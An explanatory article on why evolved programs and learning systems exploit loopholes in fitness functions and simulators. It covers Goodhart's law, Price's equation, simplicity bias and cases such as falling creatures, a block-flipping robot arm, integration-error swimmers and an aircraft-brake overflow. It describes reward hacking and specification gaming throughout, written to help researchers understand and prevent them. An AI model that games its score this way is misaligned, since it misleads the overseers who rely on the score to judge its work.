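# Reward specification in evolutionary computation: why evolved programs exploit accidents of the test setup

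## What is evolutionary computation, and when does an evolved program cheat?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that breeds solutions to problems instead of designing them. A computer generates many candidate solutions at random, then repeatedly scores them with an automatic test, discards the poor ones and makes altered copies of the rest. Engineers have used it to produce computer programs, electronic circuits, lenses and robot controllers. The idea came from biological evolution, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out that the process needs only copying, variation and selection, and doesn't depend on DNA or any other particular material.

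A fitness function automatically scores candidates, and the computer uses the scores to choose which ones to copy. Some experiments have no explicit fitness function. Instead, digital organisms compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest fill the population. Engineers usually want a particular result, so they write a fitness function to stand for it, much as a horse breeder might pair the fastest animals.

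The winners of such a search sometimes score very well but are useless. Practitioners traded stories about this for decades, mostly by word of mouth, until Lehman and colleagues asked for accounts on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand accounts. The collection is good evidence that these failures are familiar across the field, but it can't be used to estimate what share of experiments go wrong, because the organisers were looking for surprises.

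### The evolutionary loop

Suppose an engineer wants a cart to cross a room and stop at a door. The floor is a grid, and the door is in the east wall, four squares due east of the start. Each candidate is a list of six moves (north, south, east or west). The fitness function is how many squares east of its start the cart finishes, and the wall limits this to four.

The computer begins with an initial population of four random lists and scores them.

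| Candidate | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | E N E W S E | 2 |
| B | W W N E S N | −1 |
| C | E E S N W N | 1 |
| D | S W N N W E | −1 |

Selection keeps A and C and deletes the others. Recombination then builds a child from parts of two parents. Joining the first half of C to the second half of A gives E E S W S E, which scores 2. Mutation makes a small random change, here turning the child's fourth move from west to east. The result, E E S E S E, scores 4. The computer fills the remaining places with more children, scores the new population, and repeats the cycle.

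After one generation, the best child has a perfect score, but it leaves the cart two squares south of the door, in front of a blank wall.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. Each candidate controller was a list of 36 numbers that governed the timing and size of the joint movements. Each number could take 21 values, which allows roughly 10^47 different controllers. The computer started with 400 random controllers. It then copied a stored controller, gave each number a 5% chance of being replaced with a random value, and simulated five seconds of walking. It kept the copy if the robot travelled farther than it had with the stored controller of the same type. The computer repeated this process 40 million times, using mutation without recombination.

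The main branches of the field differ in what they breed:

- Genetic algorithms work on strings of symbols, like the cart's moves, and traditionally rely heavily on recombination.
- Genetic programming breeds computer programs, by swapping and altering pieces of code.
- Evolution strategies work on lists of real numbers, which the computer shifts by small random amounts.
- Neuroevolution breeds artificial neural networks, changing the strengths of their connections and sometimes the wiring as well.

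### The goal, the score and everything else

The engineer's intended goal was to get the cart to the door. The fitness function measured eastward progress, which only approximates that goal. The test setup is everything that affects a score: the fitness function, the floor plan, the starting square, the code that updates the cart's position and the computer that runs it. Here, reward specification means choosing the fitness function.

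Suppose the engineer corrects the score to measure distance from the door and adds chairs to the room, always in the same places. A fixed list of moves can steer the cart around the chairs to the door without sensing anything. If the engineer wanted a cart that can cross any furnished room, the position of these chairs is an incidental feature, meaning a property of the test setup that affects or predicts the score but isn't part of the intended goal.

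An exploit is an evolved solution that scores well through a loophole or an incidental feature without achieving the intended goal. The wider term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, from reinforcement learning (a different method of learning by trial and error), the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

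"Reward hacking" means much the same. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes it from negative side effects, where a solution achieves the goal but causes damage that the fitness function doesn't measure. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the right room causes a side effect, while a cleaning robot that makes new messes to earn points for clearing them is hacking its reward.

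### Goodhart's law

Economists and auditors met this problem before programmers did. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. He said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern then popularized the law.

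Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unusual candidates for which the old relationship no longer holds. Selection alone can cause both, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as an important case of such pressure. The causal variant involves an intervention that breaks the link between measure and goal, and the adversarial variant requires an agent with its own aims.

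How much harm follows depends on the errors. Write M for the score, G for real achievement and ξ for the discrepancy, so that M = G + ξ. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask what happens to the average G among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. Take the case where G and ξ are independent, both follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ. The average G then approaches

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

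If G has three times the variance of ξ, about three quarters of a very high score comes from G. Harder selection still yields more of the goal, even though score differences among the top candidates become less and less reliable as a measure of differences in achievement. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

When ξ is heavy-tailed, however, enormous discrepancies are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. If G is light-tailed, the top scores then come mostly from discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies accompany low achievement, and the average G among top scorers falls towards zero.

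A bug that yields a far higher score than doing the task as intended resembles the heavy-tailed case, which may help explain how one exploit can take over a population. The resemblance is loose because the model applies a cut-off to a fixed distribution, while evolutionary search builds each generation from the programs selected from the previous one.

### What "cheating" means

Researchers often write, as shorthand, that evolution cheated or outwitted them. Nothing in the list E E S E S E represents a door, an engineer or a rule, and the loop that produced it only compared numbers. Lehman and colleagues use such language freely, but they also state that evolution lacks foresight and intention.

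"Cheating" therefore describes a mismatch between a result and what the experimenter wanted, so nobody can identify it by reading the program alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher using a video game to compare learning algorithms may not care whether a high score came through a loophole, while somebody who wants blocks stacked cares a great deal. They attribute the fault to the task specification, not the algorithm.

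### Three kinds of surprise, and a test

A loophole in the scoring rule would remain even in a perfect simulator on a perfect computer, so the remedy is a better rule. One example is the cart at the blank wall. Another is the tall creatures of the computer artist Karl Sims, which earned points for ground speed by falling over.

Some evolved programs score well by depending on an incidental feature of the test setup, even though the fitness function may be sound. Examples include the blind route between the chairs, programs that exploit simulator bugs, and Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on quirks of one particular chip. Rewriting the fitness function may not help; the experimenter has to vary the feature or remove it.

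Some surprising results look like defects but are legitimate solutions. Lehman and colleagues recount how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design wires each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers gently towards the source. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in lopsided circles that drifted towards the light. These robots worked at motor speeds too high for the standard design, coped better with differences between individual machines and got stuck in corners less often.

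A practical way to tell these outcomes apart is to change the suspected feature, keep the purpose the same, and see whether the solution still serves it. The blind route fails when the chairs are moved, and the cart loses its perfect score when distance from the door replaces eastward progress as the measure. The spinning robots, however, still reach the light when their motors run faster.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

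The six-legged robot is a harder case. Cully and colleagues wanted many different gaits, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. They classified gaits by whether each foot touched the ground 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time, and kept the fastest gait for each combination. Six feet give 15,625 combinations, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground at all times. The team assumed this was impossible, but the search produced a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows with its feet in the air. The team described this result in its *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"* (2015). Lehman and colleagues, a group that includes all four of the robot's researchers, published it again with pictures and a link to a video.

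The definition of contact is suspect because it counted feet and ignored elbows. If the software had counted every part of the leg, it would have put this gait elsewhere in the collection. The robot would still travel, though, and a robot with ruined feet could still use the gait. The simulation also ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its stride. If it had included them, foot contact would no longer be exactly zero, but the gait would be the same. The purpose was to collect varied ways to move, so elbow-walking is a valid solution, and Lehman and colleagues classify it as one.

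Whether elbow-walking is cheating is harder to judge on the physical robot, which estimated its speed with a camera mounted on top. When damage made the robot flip over, the distance readings could be wrong by several metres in either direction, so Cully and colleagues set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero. (At its median speed of 0.32 metres per second, the undamaged robot covers 1.6 metres in a five-second trial.) Without this correction, a robot lying on its back could have outscored every real gait, but the correction would probably also have given an upside-down crawl a bad score, however well it moved. Elbow-walking upside down does move the robot, but it would hardly suit one that needs its camera to look for earthquake survivors, which is one of the uses the team proposed.

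### Where the test gives no clear answer

Every solution depends on some conditions. Before a visit by senior scientists, the same team's university waxed the laboratory floor, and a gait that the researchers had tested many times stopped working. Strictly speaking, that gait fails the test, because it stopped working when the surface changed. But few people would call it an exploit, since it had worked properly on the floor it was made for. The experimenter has to decide how wide a range of floors the gait is meant to handle.

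The same difficulty arises with digital organisms that Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense food beneath them and the direction of the next turn, but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step too many and incur a small penalty. Instead, one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant solution, and it is one for that trail. But a fixed count would presumably fail on a longer or shorter trail, so whether the organism cheated depends on whether the goal was to follow this trail or trails in general.

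By contrast, Babak Hodjat evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one chosen input signal, and the winning set seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, every answer was right. The rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Changing that order might well break the solution, but all programs depend on how their language executes them, and this one did everything the task required.

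The test also covers only features that somebody has thought to change. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind a faulty specification usually concern details the designer never thought of. A solution that has survived every change so far may therefore still depend on something nobody has tried changing.

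## Why does selection favour shortcuts that nobody intended?

An evolutionary search copies programs by score alone, and the score depends on the whole test setup. Points gained through an accident of the setup, such as the time a disk takes to load a file, therefore count as much as points gained through skill. Any trait that raises a program's score tends to spread if programs differ in it and pass it on to their copies. A bug can therefore favour some programs over others only if they don't all get the same bonus from it.

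### Price's equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published a formula for how selection changes a population. For a search that copies programs exactly, and in proportion to their scores, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

- z is any measurable trait of a program. For a yes-or-no trait, such as using a certain shortcut, z is 1 for programs that have it and 0 for the rest.
- z̄ is the average of z over the population, which for a yes-or-no trait is the share of programs that have it. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
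- w is a program's fitness, here its score, and w̄ is the average score.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of score and trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when programs with more of the trait tend to score higher.

The full equation has another term, for differences between parents and their offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, treats the covariance as the part of evolutionary change due to selection, and the other term as everything else, including mutation. The other term is zero when offspring are exact copies of their parents.

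The trait in the equation can be anything. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives eye colour and mating behaviour as examples, and *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the equation to evolutionary algorithms. The equation has no term for what the experimenter wanted, and the trait doesn't have to cause the high score. If a useless piece of code is in the same program as a shortcut, it covaries with the score and spreads too.

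Some biologists think the equation explains very little. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it a tautology that can fool people into believing they have built a model. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but he values it for separating selection from other causes of change. The objection matters here because the equation can't explain why a shortcut scores well. It also doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several generations, which takes further assumptions about how each kind of program will score later.

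### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose 100 programs answer yes-or-no questions. Five use a shortcut, such as a pattern in the order of the questions, and score 0.9. Twenty have some real skill and score 0.6. The other 75 guess and score 0.5. The computer copies programs in proportion to their scores, without mutation, and each kind of program keeps the same score throughout.

Let w be a program's score, and let z be 1 if the program uses the shortcut and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.54. The average of w × z is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the product of the two averages is 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.027. The covariance is the difference, 0.018. Dividing it by the average score gives 0.018 / 0.54 = 0.033, so the shortcut's share rises by 3.3 percentage points in one generation, from 5% to 8.3%.

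To continue, multiply each group's share by its score and divide by the current average score.

| Generation | Shortcut | Some skill | Guessing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 22.2% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 54.1% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 31.1% | 24.5% | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 7 | 67.6% | 15.8% | 16.6% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 0.87 |

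At first selection favours skill as well as the shortcut, because the skilled programs' score of 0.6 is above the average. By the third generation the shortcut has pushed the average above 0.6. From then on the covariance between skill and score is negative, and the skilled programs' share shrinks even though they are as good as before. The shortcut overtakes them in the fourth generation and reaches 90% of the population in the tenth. An experimenter who watched only the average score would see steady progress.

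These are expected shares. In a real population of 100, chance could speed up the takeover, delay it, or eliminate the shortcut while only a few programs have it. Many searches use much stronger selection than this one. If the computer copied only the five top scorers, the shortcut would fill the population in one generation.

### Why randomising a feature removes the advantage

If the experimenter instead puts the questions in a new random order for every test, the pattern disappears and programs that rely on it score 0.5, the same as guessers. The average falls to 0.52, and the covariance between shortcut and score becomes 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.52 × 0.05 = −0.001. It is slightly negative because the skilled programs raise the average above 0.5. After ten generations, skilled programs make up 61% of the population and shortcut programs 2.5%.

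The shortcut code is still there, and the fitness function hasn't changed. Randomising worked because it stopped the code from raising the score.

Recovery takes longer if the experimenter notices late. If randomising begins in the tenth generation, when the skilled group is down to 6.2%, that group needs another 15 generations to reach half the population. In a search that copies only the top scorers, the skilled group would already have vanished, and mutation would have to produce it again.

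Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were evolving neural networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed the edible objects at random every generation so that no network could inherit the answer. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could make every choice after the first correctly by doing the opposite of whatever had just been right. They solved the problem by randomising the order.

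Some ways of randomising the order still leave a shortcut. If each item is food or poison with equal chance, regardless of what came before, the alternating rule is right half the time. If the experimenter instead shuffles two foods and two poisons, then after a food, two of the three other items are poison, so the rule is right two times in three. With ten of each it is right 53% of the time, which still leaves a small covariance for selection to act on. The order must also keep changing, because a random order reused in every generation is a fixed feature of the test setup, and a program can evolve to encode it.

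### Why shortcuts often come first

Price's equation describes what happens to a shortcut only after mutation or recombination has produced it. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the intended outcome. They base this on practitioners' experience, without measurements, but it is plausible for two reasons. A shortcut may require fewer changes to an existing program, and more of the possible programs may use the shortcut than the intended solution.

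A shortcut can win simply because it appears first. Suppose one new program in 1,000 has the shortcut and one in a million has the intended skill. A search that makes 100 new programs per generation will take about 10 generations to find the shortcut and 10,000 to find the skill. In the worked example, the shortcut spread from 5% to 90% of the population in 10 generations. A skilled program that appears later has to compete with a population that already scores 0.9. If partial steps towards the skill lower the score, a problem known as deception, the skill could take far longer to appear.

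Many of the light-seeking robots in *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) drove in lopsided circles, and they show how much the contents of the search space may matter. The eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, shared a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each had a tiny neural network with one input, which was 1 if the left light sensor detected more light than the right and 0 otherwise. Four whole numbers between −8 and 7 set the speeds of the two wheels, which allows 16⁴ = 65,536 different controllers. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast its numbers, and less successful robots nearby were more likely to adopt them.

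Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, report that spinning solutions fill an extremely large part of this space. The expected design, which steers gently towards the light, needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. They don't give figures, but the wiring allows a rough count. If wheel speed follows the network's output directly, about 70% of the 65,536 controllers make the robot turn the same way whichever sensor is brighter. About 10% always make it turn towards the brighter side, and only some of those also drive forwards at a suitable speed. The 70% includes robots that circle on the spot or drift away from the lamp, so the share of successful spinners is lower. Still, a random change is much more likely to produce a robot that circles than one that steers as expected.

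In 2002, Watson and colleagues listed a larger share of the search space, higher performance and greater tolerance of mutation as possible explanations for why the robots evolved to spin. The experiment doesn't prove that the larger share decided the outcome, because spinning also works at higher motor speeds than the expected design. Watson and colleagues attributed this to how rarely the robots checked their sensors.

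### Does evolution prefer simple solutions?

Isolating the effect of volume requires competing solutions with equal scores. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, did this by simulating square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. Each genome was a string of bits that specified which edges bond. All 13,079,255 shapes made of exactly 16 squares got the same top score. The computer copied genomes in proportion to their scores, as in the worked example, but with mutation.

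Seventeen of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn. They make up about a millionth of the possible shapes, but they were about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Selection explains why the winners had 16 squares, but it can't explain the symmetry, because fitness didn't depend on symmetry. A symmetric shape repeats its parts, so the genome has to specify less, and more genomes therefore produce that shape. When the team generated 100 million genomes at random, the frequency of each shape closely predicted how often it won in the evolutionary runs.

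Volume can even outweigh a difference in score. In a model of RNA folding, *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) found that common structures could take over a population because much fitter but rarer ones, though potentially within reach, didn't appear in time.

The nearest test with computer programs is in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022). Each program had six instructions and turned three true-or-false inputs into one output. There are 6.4 × 10¹³ such programs but only 256 possible functions, where a function is a complete set of answers to the eight input combinations. In a random sample of a billion programs, almost 109 million computed the function that always answers "false", and 17 of the 256 functions didn't appear at all.

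Hu and colleagues then ran searches that accepted a mutation only if it did not lower the score. Only 772 programs in the sample computed one difficult target. Several other functions match this target on seven of the eight input combinations, so they all earn the same score. Two of them had more than a million programs each, while four others had between 1,200 and 2,900. The searches passed through the two common functions far more often, and many never reached the target within their 2,000 steps.

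Unused instructions are the reason. There are 200 possible instructions, so a function that needs only two of a program's six instructions leaves four free, which can be filled in up to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways. A function that needs five leaves one free, which can be filled in 200 ways. Hu and colleagues expect a similar, though perhaps less obvious, effect when program length can vary. They caution that the results might not apply to systems in which a genome guides growth.

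Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general argument for expecting such patterns. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Imagine a monkey typing at random. To type "01" 500 times in a row, it has to hit 1,000 correct keys. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, 21 correct keys are enough, because they can spell out an instruction to print "01" 500 times. With genomes in place of typed programs, the result is approximately

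P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where P(x) is the chance that a random genome produces the result x, and K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, often based on how far a compression program can shrink its description. The constants a and b depend on the system that turns genomes into results. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper limit on the probability by a factor of 1,024.

The formula sets only an upper limit, so a simple result can still be rare. Complex results may also be more likely as a group than simple ones, because there are so many of them. The system must also meet certain conditions, mainly that it has many more genomes than results and that its rules are simple. When Dingle and colleagues used a large table of random numbers as the rules, some results were much more common than others, but the common ones weren't especially simple. *Bias in the arrival of variation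 can dominate over natural selection* reports a simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer grows from a few genes. However, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* states that nobody has yet determined which systems show the bias. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes.

This work supports the claim that search tends to find common behaviours before rare ones, and that simple behaviours are often common. That explains shortcuts only where the shortcut is simpler than the intended solution. "Do the opposite of last time" is simpler than learning which objects are poisonous. But a program that passes a test by storing the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions needs about 1,000 bits for the answers alone, while a rule that works them out stays the same length however many questions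 there are. A bias towards simplicity then favours the rule. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) uses this bias to explain why neural networks often do well on data they weren't trained on. So the bias helps the experimenter rather than the shortcut when the test is broad and has no easy pattern in it.

### Selecting for luck

Scores can also mislead when there is no pattern. Suppose 100 programs each guess the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. On average, a program gets 10 right. But the best of the 100 will get about 15.5 right on average, and there is an 88% chance that at least one program gets 15 or more. On 20 new questions, the winner will get about 10 right.

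Selection also rewards luck as well as ability, an effect known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose 80 programs guess and are right half the time, while 20 skilled programs are right 60% of the time. On a 20-question test, an average of 1.7 guessers and 2.5 skilled programs will score 15 or more, so about two in five of these high scorers are guessers. On a 200-question test, guessers make up only about 2% of the programs that score 60% or more, because luck averages out over more questions. Testing more candidates makes the problem worse. If luck follows a bell curve, the luckiest of 100 equally able programs scores about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level, and the luckiest of a million scores about 4.9 above.

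If the questions are new in each generation, a guesser's luck doesn't pass to its copies. Selection on noise then wastes effort and lets good programs die out by chance, but it doesn't build on lucky scores. Reusing the same 20 questions can make luck heritable, and the particular questions become an incidental feature of the test. Suppose a program always gives the same answer to a given question, and 15 of its answers happen to be right. Its copies will also get 15. A mutation that corrects one more answer raises the score to 16, and the search can reach 20 without producing a program that can answer a new question.

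Programs can inherit a tendency to take risks even though they don't inherit the luck that made it pay off. Suppose 50 programs always score 0.6, and another 50 score 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. The risky programs average 0.3, so copying programs in proportion to score would tend to reduce their share. But about 15 of them will score 1, so if the computer keeps only the top ten programs, risky ones will usually take every place. A search that records each program's best score and never retests the program has a similar weakness, because one lucky run can protect a poor program indefinitely.

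### What is particular to evolution?

Much of this applies to any method that optimises a score. A person who wrote 100 programs at random and kept the best would also select for luck and accidents of the test. Volume matters in neural networks too. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute simple functions, and that ordinary training produces those functions with similar probabilities.

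A search that copies and mutates programs can favour a shortcut over a higher-scoring solution if the shortcut survives mutation better. Suppose the intended solution scores 0.9 but mutation ruins half its offspring, while a shortcut scores 0.6 and loses only a tenth. The intended solution then multiplies in proportion to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the shortcut in proportion to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the shortcut spreads faster. Price's equation has a term for this effect, which drops out when copying is exact. Common solutions are likely to have this advantage. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists as a general property of such systems that traits produced by more genomes withstand mutation better.

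Evolution also needs no gradient. Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts each number in the network according to how a small change to it would alter the score. Calculating that effect requires a formula that connects the numbers to the score. Gradient descent can pick up an accidental pattern in the training data, because the data are part of the formula. But if the score also depends on the temperature of a chip, and the formula leaves temperature out, the calculation can't take it into account. An evolutionary search needs only the final score, so any part of the machine that affects the score can influence which programs it copies. This is how Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit could come to depend on quirks of one chip that no designer had described in a formula.

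Like evolutionary computation, random search needs no gradient, and a reinforcement learning program usually learns by acting in its surroundings, without a formula for how they work. Lehman leaves open whether the lack of gradients gives evolutionary computation different safety problems from the rest of machine learning.

What the search can vary may matter more. The six-legged robot's controllers contained only joint settings, so no mutation could make one read a file. A search that varies machine code or a chip's wiring can produce designs that use far more of the test setup.

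## How did evolved creatures exploit simulated physics and scoring rules?

Evolution can exploit the rule that scores a simulated creature's movement, and mistakes in the program that calculates that movement, even when the search varies only the creature's body and nervous system. Karl Sims encountered both problems in 1994 while evolving creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature had a small network that read its sensors and drove its joints, and the search varied body and network together. Populations typically numbered 300, the best fifth survived each generation, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents a video with outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

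### Falling instead of walking, toppling instead of jumping

Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, and scored them by their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

A falling pole shows why tall creatures scored well. If the base stays put, the centre of the pole moves sideways by half the pole's height. The centre of a 4-metre pole moves 2 metres, an average of 0.2 metres per second over the ten-second test. Doubling the height doubles the score, and lengthening a block takes a much simpler mutation than coordinating several joints.

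Sims kept speed as the measure but changed the start of the test. The computer first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so tall creatures fell before scoring began. In the swimming test, speed near the end counted for more, so a single hard push at the start earned little.

Falling over isn't always an exploit. Sims also held contests for control of a cube, and some very tall creatures won by toppling onto it before their opponents arrived. This was inelegant, but it achieved the goal of the contest.

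Peter Krcah, who extended Sims's work with a different simulator, tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah changed the function to fix this, and evolution exploited the new one too.

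The second fitness function measured the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower would now score almost nothing. Yet some new creatures were extremely tall and improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Krcah watched them and found out why. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung upwards as the body turned over. A foot on a 70-centimetre pole can rise about 70 centimetres this way without any jump.

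One of Sims's own measures of jumping would have defeated both tricks. The computer measured the height of whichever body part was lowest at each moment, and the score was the greatest of these heights. A toppling creature has its head on the ground while its foot is in the air, so it scores almost nothing. Krcah's rule measured the block that was lowest at the start, even after it was no longer the lowest.

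Other scoring rules have failed because they left out something every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary search. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological measure of how well the waves lined up. The resulting layouts scored very well, but an expert immediately rejected them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

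### Free energy from arithmetic

Even a good measure of jumping fails if an error in the simulator can throw the creature into the air. Some of Sims's jumpers triggered such an error in the collision code by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together, and it launched them upwards.

The swimmers exploited a more general weakness. A computer can't follow motion continuously, so it advances time in steps. Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. A weight on a spring shows the error this causes. The weight has a mass of 1 and starts at rest, 1 unit from the spring's resting point. The spring pulls it back with a force equal to its distance from that point. With steps of half a second, each new position is the old position plus half the old speed, and each new speed is the old speed minus half the old position.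 The energy is half the sum of the squares of position and speed.

| Time (seconds) | Position | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 1.22 |

A real spring without friction would keep an energy of 0.50. This one has more than doubled it in two seconds, because every step multiplies the energy by

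1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the spring oscillates (here, 1). With steps of a tenth of a second, the same spring gains only 1% per step. But a spring that oscillates ten times as fast doubles its energy at every step.

As with a simulated spring, the errors in simulating a swimming creature grew with the speed of its movements. Lehman and colleagues report that Euler's method worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

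Sims's published system used a different method, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which calculates the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and shortens the step if necessary. Even with a fixed step, the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method it builds on makes the spring lose only about 0.02% of its energy in half a second, whereas Euler's method adds 25%.

Rounding can also create energy. If a simulator rounds energy to whole numbers, a creature that uses 0.4 of its 100 units has 99.6 left, which rounds back to 100. The creature can repeat this forever. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, the parallel computer on which Sims evolved the creatures, reported that evolution once exploited a rounding error on that machine. The story is plausible, since Sims also warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit even round-off errors, but it is an anecdote and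 deserves less weight than the cases that the experimenters wrote up themselves. Such stories can spread without being true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces many versions of a tale about a neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened.

### The aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to evolve programs that control a brake for landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and a computer slows it by adjusting the pressure on two drums. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected a long search. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

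The cause was overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space set aside to store it. One byte, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 takes it back to 0, so a force of 256 is stored as 0 and a force of 260 as 4. Simulators use much larger ranges than this, so the evolved programs had to brake with enormous force to cause an overflow. The simulator then sometimes calculated the force on the hook as zero. Low forces earned high scores because they are gentle on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, so a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft received a perfect score.

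Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, published this account about 20 years later, and some details remain unclear. If the whole simulator had treated the force as zero, the aircraft would have kept rolling. Presumably one part of the program used the huge force to stop it, while another recorded the stress as zero. The usual computer format for fractional numbers stores a special value for infinity when a result is too large, rather than returning to zero, so the simulator may have converted the force to a whole number at some point. The account also describes a brake on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes one on a runway. These uncertainties give little reason to doubt the exploit, which Feldt saw at first hand.

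In the 1998 experiment, the program had 335 metres to stop an aircraft that weighed between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. It chose a new brake pressure after every 10 metres of cable. It also had to keep the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity, and the force on the hook below a limit set for each aircraft. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking these limits, so a perfect program scored zero.

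Near-perfect results within a few generations were a good reason for suspicion. Feldt ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs and 200 generations per run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs still failed 392 landings, the worst failed 3,609, and the average was about 1,300.

### When a simulator cuts corners

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small flexible cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the ground.

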